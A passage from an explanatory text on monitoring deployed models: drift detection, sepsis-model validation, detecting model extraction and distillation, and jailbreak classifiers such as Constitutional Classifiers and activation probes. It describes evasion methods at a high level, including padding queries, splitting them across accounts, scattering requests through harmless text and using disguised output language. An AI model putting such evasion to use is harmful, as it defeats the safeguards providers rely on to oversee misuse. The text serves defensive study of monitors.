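To test whether out-of-scope use caused an alarm, the investigator can remove every request outside the written statement of intended use and rerun the shift test. If the shift disappears, those requests caused it. This test would detect a run of teenagers but not the hospice referrals. To find those, the investigator has to check the records of who opened each score.

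The hospital can block the new use at once, but if that use serves a real need, staff may turn to something worse. A better response would be to collect outcomes for a sample of the new cases, measure the error rate, and then either extend the written scope or keep the block. The sepsis case below shows why a new site should count as new scope even when its patients look similar.

### Reproducing the shift on labelled data

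A broken data feed and a changed population can produce identical live data. Suppose a music streaming service predicts which subscribers will leave, and recorded listening falls. People may be listening less, in which case more of them will probably leave. Or the system may have failed to match some users to their listening records and filled the gaps with zeros, which doesn't change those users' risk of leaving.

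*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, by Leest and colleagues, first shows what happens when an operator assumes the wrong cause. Importance weighting estimates live performance by giving more weight to labelled reference cases that resemble the live ones, so it treats a shift as a change in population. Optimal transport pairs live cases with labelled reference cases and uses their labels, so it treats a shift as a change in how the system records the same people. The table gives the average error in the churn model's estimated F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

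| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the listening records became zeros | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only when its assumption was true. When both changes happened at once, ignoring the shift gave a better estimate than either method.

Their own method reproduces both changes on reference data, for which the outcomes are known. Suppose the hospital's laboratory feed fails for 60 percent of patients and the software fills in an average value:

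1. Delete the laboratory result for a random 60 percent of reference patients and fill in the same average.
2. Reweight the reference patients to match live patients on inputs that the fault did not touch, such as age and ward.
3. Run the model on these altered patients and compare its predictions with the known outcomes. The result estimates current performance.
4. Restore the laboratory results, keep the weights and measure performance again. The difference estimates what repairing the feed would gain.

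If V is performance, G_live the current population, M_live the current state of the data feeds and M_fixed the same state with one fault repaired, then

repair gain = V(G_live, M_fixed) − V(G_live, M_live)

The team tested this on 12 public datasets and on records of subscriptions, taxi trips and loans, using three kinds of model. The population differences in these records were real, but the team introduced the data faults, which were missing values, out-of-date values and changed codes or scales. The next table shows the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, when values were missing.

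| Data | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport | Reproducing both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve public datasets | 3.4 | 2.6 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| Subscription churn | 13.5 | 4.9 | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| Loan default | 6.7 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

Estimates of repair gain improved consistently when the team reproduced the population change as well as the fault. For accuracy on the churn data with missing values, the average error fell from 1.6 to 0.9 points. The advantage is clear in the first two rows and small in the third. For the F1 score on loans with missing values, assuming no change was best.

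The method had an advantage in these experiments because the team specified which faults were present. When the team introduced four faults at once and hid some of them from the method, its errors grew with the number hidden. Like other methods that make estimates without live labels, it also can't account for concept drift. It is best suited to an operator who has already found several faults in the logs and has to decide which to fix first.

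The team illustrated this with 12 weeks of the churn model, in which labels arrived after 37 days and five faults developed together. In week 6, a large share of users lost their profile data, but repairing this would have gained little. The most valuable repair was to a changed table of payment types. In week 9, the most valuable repair was to correct amounts of money recorded in the wrong units. The method identified that repair but underestimated its benefit. Without the population weights, it would have predicted that the repair would make the model slightly worse.

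In week 8, however, the method missed a sharp drop in performance. The share of users leaving had nearly doubled since the week before, for reasons the team could not establish. In week 12, refreshing the out-of-date listening data would have lowered the F1 score, because the loss in recall outweighed the gain in precision. Operators should therefore check how a repair affects the model rather than assume that correct data will improve every measure. The case is a simulation on historical records, and the team says it has not yet tested the method on real incidents.

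### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital records software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 sepsis cases. Its recall was 33 percent, its precision 12 percent and its false-positive rate about 17 percent. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time. Its AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

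The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap largely to how Epic defined the outcome. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that mattered less to patients.

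The mismatch was present at launch, so the model could fail in this way without any drift, and only a check against the hospital's own outcomes could reveal the mismatch.

Later studies of the first version found very uneven results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) examined that version in two county emergency departments in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. A later review counts their study among several that showed poor performance.

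Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Each hospital can train the new version on its own patients, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that it uses a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had first tuned it to their own records. They set the threshold at each site to give a recall of 60 percent.

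| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% recall, out of 100 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The second version did better than the first at every site, but a new site still needs its own validation. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would detect fewer than 60 percent of its sepsis cases, even though both sites run the same product for the same purpose. Performance was also weaker at the two sites made up only of specialist referral hospitals, where patients are more complex and sepsis more often begins after admission.

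The last row concerns scope within a single hospital. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet. The researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis during that hour, so the accuracy figures don't apply to those patients. A hospital can use a query to find first-hour scores produced without a blood count and hide them.

These figures may still overstate the model's performance. Under the clinical definition, a case counts as sepsis only when doctors order cultures and antibiotics, and an alert might prompt them to do so. Sepsis rates didn't rise after the new version was introduced, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. Even so, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for every case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version,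 and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### Sepsis alerts during COVID-19

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9 to 21 percent. The number of patients fell by 35 percent, from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363.

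Part of the rise could have come from healthier patients staying away. If none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share to about 14 percent. The other 410 alerts a day need a different explanation, such as sicker patients or false alerts. The figures count alerts, not confirmed sepsis, so they don't show which it was.

In 2021, Finlayson and colleagues described a hospital that withdrew its sepsis alert during the pandemic. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*, a later review, attributes such a withdrawal to changing patient demographics. Demographics may be only part of the cause, because COVID-19 also causes fever and rapid breathing, which are common signs of sepsis. If these readings often came from COVID-19 instead of sepsis, recalibrating for a new mix of patients would not have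 been enough. Retraining would have required labelled COVID-19 cases, which hospitals did not have at first, so withdrawal was probably the only quick fix.

Slower changes also add up. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 to patients from 2017–2019. About 11 of every 100 patients had sepsis. The model missed one more of those 11 than it would have in 2008–2010, and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89.

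### Would accuracy have revealed the change?

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) looked for data drift at the start of the pandemic in 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system near Toronto. Their model looked for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. They tracked its average AUROC and ran an MMD test to compare samples of 500 images from different months. The test used a combination of compressed images and model outputs.

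The AUROC barely changed during the first wave of COVID-19, but the MMD test detected both the arrival of the disease and the end of the wave, though with a delay. Tracking AUROC alone would have missed a change that was obvious to radiologists. The team did not correct for repeated testing, so an isolated alarm would be weak evidence of a shift, but these alarms coincided with a known event.

By the definition used earlier, this was a benign shift, at least as measured by average AUROC. But an average can hide larger changes in individual findings. When the team artificially changed the share of patients from each hospital site, the average scores moved by less than 3 percent, while the F1 scores for individual findings moved more. The model's task also did not include recognising COVID-19 itself, so its AUROC could not show whether it was useful for the new disease.

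The strongest reason to track the inputs as well is that a hospital's labeled sample can stop representing its patients. Suppose a hospital has a doctor review 90 men and 10 women each month because that matches its patients, and the model errs on 10 percent of men and 20 percent of women. The estimated error rate is 11 percent. If the population flips to 90 percent women, the true rate rises to 19 percent, but the estimate stays at 11 because the doctor still reviews 90 men and 10 women. A test on the inputs would reveal the mismatch between the sample and the patients.

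Input tests can also miss shifts. With 4,000 images in each sample, the combined test detected a 5 percent increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in those over 65 only when it reached 30 percent. The team could not explain the difference. When the team raised the share of men, the test with 500 images found none of the increases significant, including the largest.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, went further and constructed a change that could not affect the model. The last layer of their X-ray networks turns 1,024 internal numbers, h, into 18 outputs, z:

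z = Wh + b

If a change δ to the internal numbers h satisfies Wδ = 0, then W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b, so every output stays the same. There are 1,013 independent directions in which h can move without changing the outputs. The team moved h in one such direction, by three different amounts in each of two networks. A test on a compressed version of h raised an alarm all six times, while a test on five of the outputs never did.

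They then altered the images in 30 ordinary ways, such as blurring or darkening them. The internal test raised alarms for 97 percent of these changes and the output test for 52 percent. The change in average predicted probabilities best predicted a rise in the Brier score (the average squared error of those probabilities), while an internal measure best predicted losses in AUROC and F1. The two networks fell short of the team's quality standard on this data, so the rankings may differ for better models. When internal features trigger an alarm but outputs are stable, an investigator has reason to look at the images before retraining anything.

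### How engineers handle false alarms

Engineers in the group discussions could easily detect shifts but found them hard to interpret. Two groups complained that extensive monitoring produces many false positives. One group now acts only when several signals change together, such as the share of missing values in an input and the distribution of predictions. This should prevent many false alarms, but it would miss a fault that replaces real values with plausible ones.

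Much of the checking is informal. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool", said one participant, whose team hears from other staff when they notice odd results. Other research has proposed causal diagrams and statistical models of outside events to explain shifts, but Leest and colleagues found no participant who used them in production. The study relies on participants' accounts of what they do, which the researchers did not check against dashboards or incident records. Leest and colleagues later remarked that drift is only weakly correlated with performance loss, based partly on Shankar and colleagues' interview study of how engineers run models in production.

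None of the field studies described here counts how many drift alarms in a live system were true. The focus groups reported "lots of false positives" but gave no number, and the sepsis studies count alerts about patients, not alarms about the model. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) says that the performance of clinical risk models in live use is understudied.

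For each alarm, a hospital can record the date, the cause, the repair, and the model's error rate once outcomes arrive. After a year, the share of alarms that coincided with a harmful shift gives the monitor's precision. To estimate recall, the hospital must also measure the error rate in periods without alarms.

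## When a shift test can reveal misuse

Tests built for changing data can also find prohibited use, because a new kind of user may send a new kind of input. In practice, this depends largely on how much of the traffic is misuse. Live traffic is the mixture described earlier. With P for ordinary use, Q for misuse and ε for the share of misuse (no longer the tolerance), its distribution is

L = (1 − ε)P + εQ

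Take any set A of inputs, such as all messages that mention passwords. Misuse changes its probability by

L(A) − P(A) = ε [Q(A) − P(A)]

The bracket lies between −1 and 1, so the total variation distance between live and ordinary traffic (the largest such change) is at most ε. It equals ε only if P and Q don't overlap. This limit holds for any choice of feature, kernel or classifier.

### How much data a rare misuse needs

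Suppose a feature occurs in a share p of ordinary inputs and in every misuse. Its live share is then p′ = p + ε(1 − p). The operator knows p exactly, uses a two-sided test at the 5 percent level and wants 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise. The number of inputs needed is about

n = [1.96 √(p(1 − p)) + 0.84 √(p′(1 − p′))]² / (p′ − p)²

With ε at 1 in 10,000, this gives:

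| Feature's share of ordinary inputs | Live share | Inputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 50.005% | about 780 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1.01% | about 8 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.02% | about 100,000 |

A provider that receives a million inputs a day would need more than two years for the first row and less than three hours for the last. (The formula is a little optimistic when counts are this small, and an exact calculation for the last row gives about 120,000.)

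The first row also depends on ordinary use staying the same for two years. Suppose the feature is that a message is in English, and the start of a school term raises the share of English messages from 50 to 50.1 percent. That increase is 20 times the effect of the misuse, and collecting more data would only make the test more sensitive to the school term. The feature would have to become twice as common in ordinary use to produce the same shift as the misuse in the last row.

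Results on real tables are consistent with this. On Trendyol's data, Pullu and colleagues' best test missed every change that affected fewer than 0.6 percent of labels, and 0.6 percent is 60 times the misuse rate assumed here.

A monitor for rare misuse therefore needs features chosen for that misuse, which requires someone to know roughly what it looks like. Alternatively, the monitor can test each account separately. If an account sends only misuse, its ε is 1. Even a feature found in half of ordinary inputs is then informative, because six inputs in a row with that feature have a two-sided p-value of 3 percent. With a Bonferroni correction for a million accounts, 26 in a row are enough.

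This calculation is too simple because it ignores that inputs from one account resemble each other. A customer who always writes in English would fail the test on the 26th message. An operator therefore has to compare each account with the range of ordinary accounts instead of with the average input. The method is also weaker when an account mixes misuse with ordinary use. If misuse makes up only 1 percent of an account's inputs, detecting it with the common feature takes about 78,000 inputs from that account.

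### Copying a model through its answers

Account-level tests are better suited to detecting copying than most other kinds of misuse. A competitor who wants to copy the hospital's risk score needs many answers and chooses inputs for what they reveal about the model. The competitor might submit an invented patient record, then resubmit it with slightly higher potassium levels until the score changes.

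Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, developed an early detector of such patterns for image classifiers. It doesn't judge whether any single image is suspicious. It examines the distances between a client's images as follows:

1. For each new image, find the class that the model assigns to it.
2. Measure the distance to the nearest earlier image from the same client in that class. To save memory, the detector stores only images that aren't too close to those it already has.
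3. Once there are more than 100 distances, remove any that lie more than three standard deviations from their mean.
4. Test whether the remaining distances follow a normal distribution, and raise an alarm if they don't.

The last step uses the Shapiro-Wilk statistic:

W = (Σ aᵢ x₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here x₍ᵢ₎ are the distances in ascending order, x̄ is their mean, and the constants aᵢ come from the values expected in a sorted normal sample. W is close to 1 when the distances look normal, and the detector raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold δ. Distances between randomly chosen points in a bounded space are roughly normal, and the team expected ordinary clients to produce roughly normal distances too. An attacker who generates images by altering earlier ones in steps of a fixed size produces many nearly identical distances.

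The team ran four attacks, including two of its own, against two classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for German traffic signs. The table shows how many queries each attacker had made when the alarm went off.

| Attack | Digits, δ = 0.96 | Traffic signs, δ = 0.87 | Traffic signs, δ = 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images, then points near a class boundary | 5,560 | 5,020 | 5,020 |
| Real images altered in small steps | 120 | 430 | 430 |
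| Real images altered in larger steps and several directions | 130 | missed | 440 |
| Real images with altered colours | not run | 550 | 440 |
| False-positive rate | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |

Most alarms came soon after the attacker switched from real or random images to constructed ones. The attack with larger steps went undetected at the lower threshold because its distances happened to match the spread of ordinary traffic sign images.

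The 0.1 percent applies to blocks of 50 queries, not to clients. A client that sends 6,000 queries fills 120 blocks, so eight such clients would average about one flagged block between them. The figure leaves out a simulated car that sent successive pictures of a sign as it approached. At the higher threshold, this harmless client set off many alarms, and Juuti and colleagues concluded that the method may not be reliable in every setting.

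An attacker who knows the test can add dummy queries until the distances look normal again. This raised the total number of queries to between four and eleven times the original, a large increase but not a prohibitive one. Using several accounts would take fewer queries. One of the attacks on the digit classifier used 1,600 queries, and an attacker who divided them among 16 accounts would never send enough from one account to start the test.

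Later attacks avoid constructed images. *D-ADD* (2025) simulated KnockoffNets, an attack that sends a classifier ordinary photographs from another collection, such as pictures of clothes for a digit classifier. The distances between photographs of clothes look about as normally distributed as those between digits, so PRADA doesn't detect the attack. An out-of-distribution score probably would, since clothes look nothing like digits, but this method works only for models with narrow reference data, such as the risk score.

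### Illicit distillation of language models

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but many providers forbid customers to train rival models this way. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One typical prompt was a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Many honest customers might write the same thing, but it became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

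In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) added campaigns by other developers. Dividing its totals by the number of accounts and days shows how much the campaigns differed.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 850 |
| Zhipu, ten days | over 3 million | 273 | about 1,100 |
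| Xiaomi, 20 days | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 13 |
| Moonshot's relayed requests, ten days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 6 |

A limit on volume might catch the first two but would not catch the last two, whose accounts were no busier on average than many office workers'. Their text was also ordinary. According to Anthropic, Xiaomi replayed conversations that its own users had held with its models, while Moonshot secretly passed its customers' requests to Claude and kept at least some of the answers. In the mixture, Q was nearly the same as P, so detection had to rely on information about the accounts, such as shared payment details or synchronised timing.

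Alibaba's campaign was easier to recognise from its text. Every request included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning between tags before answering. This reasoning is especially valuable for training another model. The exact string hardly ever occurs in ordinary use, so searching for it is similar to the case in the last row of the sample-size table. But the distiller can change the string. One company sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting reasoning, and then based a larger attack on the few that worked.

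American security agencies suggest watching for unusual use as well as unusual text. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) recommends monitoring how much each subscription is used, new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, and traffic on the scale of a large business. These signals will sometimes flag legitimate new customers who use the service heavily, and they are weaker when requests come through intermediaries. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a February letter in which OpenAI told a US House committee that Chinese companies were using third-party routers to bypass its access restrictions.

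In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. The defences include a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, and limits on moving reasoning between accounts, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* gives a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent. If that rate applies to requests, a provider handling ten million harmless requests a day could still block up to 10,000 of them. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that customers have also had to pay for some blocked requests, including legitimate ones, since 24 September.

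The drop of 90 to 99 percent covers only the extraction Anthropic recognises, so it doesn't measure recall. A distiller who learned to pass for an ordinary customer would seem to have stopped. Clubic adds that the results rest on internal evaluations and that the company doesn't know how long the defences will hold. Anthropic is also an injured party describing its competitors, although the agencies' advisory makes similar accusations. The evidence about Google is even weaker. AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026) relays a report, based on two unnamed people, that Google DeepMind noticed unusual demand and began banning suspicious accounts.

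### Unusual prompts and harmful prompts

A provider could also give each prompt an out-of-distribution score and treat the highest-scoring prompts as possible misuse. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested two such scores on 12 families of published jailbreaks. The first, perplexity, measures how badly a language model predicts the text, so it is high for gibberish. The second, MTK, compares the model's internal activations on a prompt with its activations on 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts, and measures how far the resulting pattern differs from the one usual for harmless prompts.

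The team used 200 carefully written instructions from a public collection to set each threshold so that it should flag 5 percent of harmless prompts. MTK flagged 12 to 27 percent of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model, and perplexity flagged 12 to 17 percent. The real users' prompts were unusual only compared with the carefully written instructions, so harmless prompts chosen to be odd, such as pasted error logs or poems in dialect, might be flagged even more often.

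Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought false positives close to the intended rate but lowered recall, the share of jailbreaks flagged. The table gives the average recall across the 12 families.

| Language model | MTK, 5% false positives | MTK, 1% | Perplexity, 5% | Perplexity, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 57% | 13% | 25% | 17% |
| Llama-3 | 74% | 17% | 23% | 16% |
| Mistral | 61% | 16% | 21% | 12% |
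| Vicuna | 55% | 37% | 12% | 9% |

If one prompt in 10,000 were a jailbreak, MTK on Llama-3 at the 1 percent setting would raise nearly 600 flags for each jailbreak it caught.

The averages hide large differences between attacks. One family adds a string of odd characters to a harmful request. Perplexity flagged all of these prompts on three of the four models, even at a 1 percent false positive rate. MTK on Llama-3 flagged 0.2 percent of them at a 5 percent false positive rate, although its AUROC for that family was 0.92. In a version with 850 different requests, MTK flagged 97 percent without the added string and less than 1 percent with it, so the string made harmful requests look more ordinary by MTK's measure.

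Choosing reference prompts to match a known attack helped detect that attack on Llama-3, as expected from the sample sizes, but not on Mistral. When the team replaced 200 of the harmful reference prompts with examples resembling this attack family, recall for it on Llama-3 rose from 0.2 to 100 percent, while average recall for the other 11 families fell from 79 to 73 percent. On Mistral, the same change reduced recall from 44 to 32 percent for the targeted family and from 47 to about 10 percent for the rest. An operator who adapts a detector to a recent attack therefore has to retest it on all the older ones.

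These were small, old models, and the attackers did not try to evade the detectors. Evasion would probably lower recall further. The study also counted attack prompts whether or not they produced anything harmful, and many jailbreaks fail. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tested a monitor that looks for a jailbreak's effects instead of strange wording. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the monitor detected 95.9 percent of the jailbreaks that produced harmful output and 81.5 percent of all attempts.

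## Screening single conversations for misuse

Detectors that look for unusual text miss harmful prompts that read like ordinary ones. A provider can instead train a detector on examples of what its policy prohibits and permits. Such a detector checks each conversation separately and can stop a reply before the user has seen all of it.

### From a written policy to a detector

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic built detectors for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written policy, and the method has five steps:

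1. List restricted and permitted topics. For chemical weapons, the restricted list includes obtaining controlled chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining household chemicals and school chemistry.
2. Have a language model write questions on every topic in both lists, with answers. The team used a model without safety training and removed any refusals it still produced.
3. Multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques. A language model also invents new attacks.
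4. Train a language model to tell restricted content from permitted content, adding a pool of ordinary harmless text.
5. Run the detector on harmless traffic and choose the score above which it will block.

Without the permitted list, the detector could learn to treat all chemistry as suspicious.

The last step is to set the threshold. Suppose a provider will accept flags on 0.1 percent of harmless conversations and has 100,000 harmless conversations to test on. It sets the threshold so that only the 100 highest-scoring ones exceed it. The 100,000 conversations are the detector's reference data, and the rate stays at 0.1 percent only while harmless live traffic resembles them. The jailbreak detectors described earlier flagged far more of real users' harmless prompts than intended because those prompts differed from the reference data. Sharma and colleagues used reference data from WildChat,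 a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and a set of harmless prompts that look harmful.

Generated examples of misuse let a provider train a detector before seeing any real misuse, and retrain it when the policy changes. Adding examples with more kinds of disguise generally improved recall at a fixed false-positive rate, but the examples still cover only attacks that a person anticipated or a model generated.

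### What each kind of detector reads

A guard model is the quickest option to set up, because the provider doesn't have to train it. It reads a conversation and a policy and labels the conversation "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability it gives to "unsafe" can serve as a score. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested Meta's Llama Guard 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. A provider can replace Llama Guard's categories with its own, but not Qwen3Guard's. Neither model has a category for an AI agent that obeys instructions planted in an email or web page, and both did worse at detecting that failure.

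The alternatives differ mainly in what they read and how early they can act:

| Detector | What it reads | Added cost | When it can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | Conversation and written policy | A second language model, run at each check | After each complete message |
| Input classifier | User's prompt | A small language model, run over the prompt | Before the reply starts |
| Output classifier | Reply without the prompt | A small language model, run over the reply | During the reply |
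| Exchange classifier | Prompt and reply together | A small language model, run over both | Before and during the reply |
| Activation probe | Numbers the main model has already computed | Almost none | Before and during the reply |

Rereading the whole conversation after every message adds to the computation a monitor needs. For a conversation of 20 messages, each 500 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), the monitor processes 105,000 tokens, although the conversation contains only 10,000. Providers can avoid much of this computation by storing the results for text they have already processed.

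A detector that acts during a reply has to judge unfinished text, but its training labels describe whole conversations. Two replies may begin with the same harmless paragraph, after which one becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared paragraph towards 50 percent. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's follow-up study, avoid this in the way they train their probe. At each token t, the probe computes

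z_t = w · h_t + b

where h_t contains the main model's activations from all its layers, and w and b are numbers that the probe learns. The team averages z over the latest 16 tokens, so that a single odd word won't raise an alarm. With z̄_t for this average and y for the conversation's label, the training loss is

loss = Σ u_t · L(y, σ(z̄_t)), with u_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ exp(z̄_s)

Here σ turns a score into a probability, and L is the usual penalty for a wrong probability. A token with an average score of −5 gets about 1/3,000 the weight of one with an average score of 3. The probe can therefore rate a harmless opening as harmless with almost no penalty, even if the conversation later becomes harmful. A high score anywhere in a harmless conversation brings a heavy penalty, as it should, because one flag is enough to stop a reply.

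In the team's example, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate language model with four billion parameters, small by current standards, needs about eight billion operations per token, more than 20,000 times as many.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method for getting detailed answers to most harmful questions in a field. They invited 405 participants, of whom about 183 were active. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90 percent interval 3,242 to 7,417) trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions in at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave.

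This prototype refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service, so no provider could have deployed it. The team then built a cheaper version for chemical weapons, with a longer list of permitted topics. It blocked 95 percent of a set of machine-generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent for the same model without classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, it increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Refusals increased more for questions about chemistry. The classifiers added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model.

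The two sets of results come from different systems. People attacked the prototype for thousands of hours, but the study reports no such test of the version with few refusals.

The prototype's test also had flaws that could make the prototype look either weaker or stronger than it was. The most successful participants mostly exploited the grading, either by rewording a question until it was nearly innocent or by getting very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected terms. Some of these answers would have been of little use to a criminal. But participants received payment once an answer had half the detail, so they had little reason to look for stronger attacks. One apparent success came from a software error that testing the classifier alone would have missed. The error let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged a reply.

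### A cheaper successor

Cunningham and colleagues found two weaknesses in the old design. Attackers could hide a request from the input classifier by scattering pieces of it through harmless text. They could also have the model answer in disguised language that looked innocent to an output classifier, which doesn't see the prompt. Such disguises make the model less useful to the attacker. Two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a test of advanced science questions from 74 percent to 49 and 32 percent. But the difference between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that lower performance less.

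An exchange classifier addresses both weaknesses by reading the reply together with the prompt. The team's version used 50 percent more compute than the old pair of classifiers, so they looked for ways to run it less often.

A cascade does this by sending every conversation to a cheap detector and only doubtful cases to a costly one. If the cheap detector costs c₁ per conversation, the costly one c₂, and the first passes on a share e, the average cost is

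c₁ + e · c₂

In the team's initial cascade, the first classifier used a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10 percent of traffic. With c₂ set to 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first classifier accounts for 77 percent of it. Passing on less traffic would therefore save little. Replacing the first classifier with a probe makes c₁ almost zero. The probe passed on 5.5 percent of traffic, for a total of about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the earlier figure.

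The costly detector never sees an attack that the cheap one misses, so the cheap one needs high recall. It can afford many false positives, because a flag at this stage leads only to a second check. In the final system, the second check combines both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe and the classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. In a test on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges, the pair let fewer attacks through than either detector alone or a pair of ordinary classifiers. However, the team chose the weights for this comparison using the same exchanges, which makes every pair's results look somewhat better than they should.

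The next table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost | Live traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
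| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 28 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The new system uses much less compute, although part of the saving comes from newer models and better software. The gain in robustness is less certain. At the old system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The systems also guarded different models, and the team changed the questions and payments between tests.

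No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Participants in the bounty programme also found none for the earlier cascade, but outside experts did, using automated tools and considerable effort. The result therefore shows that the final system was hard for these participants to break, but a better-equipped group might succeed.

Cunningham and colleagues contrast their refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent in the first paper. They measured 0.073 percent for the older design, so most of that difference probably comes from the choice of threshold and policy. They had set the old classifiers to flag 0.1 percent of WildChat conversations, and the classifiers flagged a slightly smaller share of live traffic. The 0.05 percent for the final system comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, during which the system recorded the refusals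 it would have made but did not act on them. Cunningham and colleagues don't report what share of those flags were correct, and that share depends heavily on how rare misuse is.

### When the monitor's own inputs shift

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyber attacks. These requests are hard to detect because people who defend computers ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. The probes read activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash while it processed a prompt.

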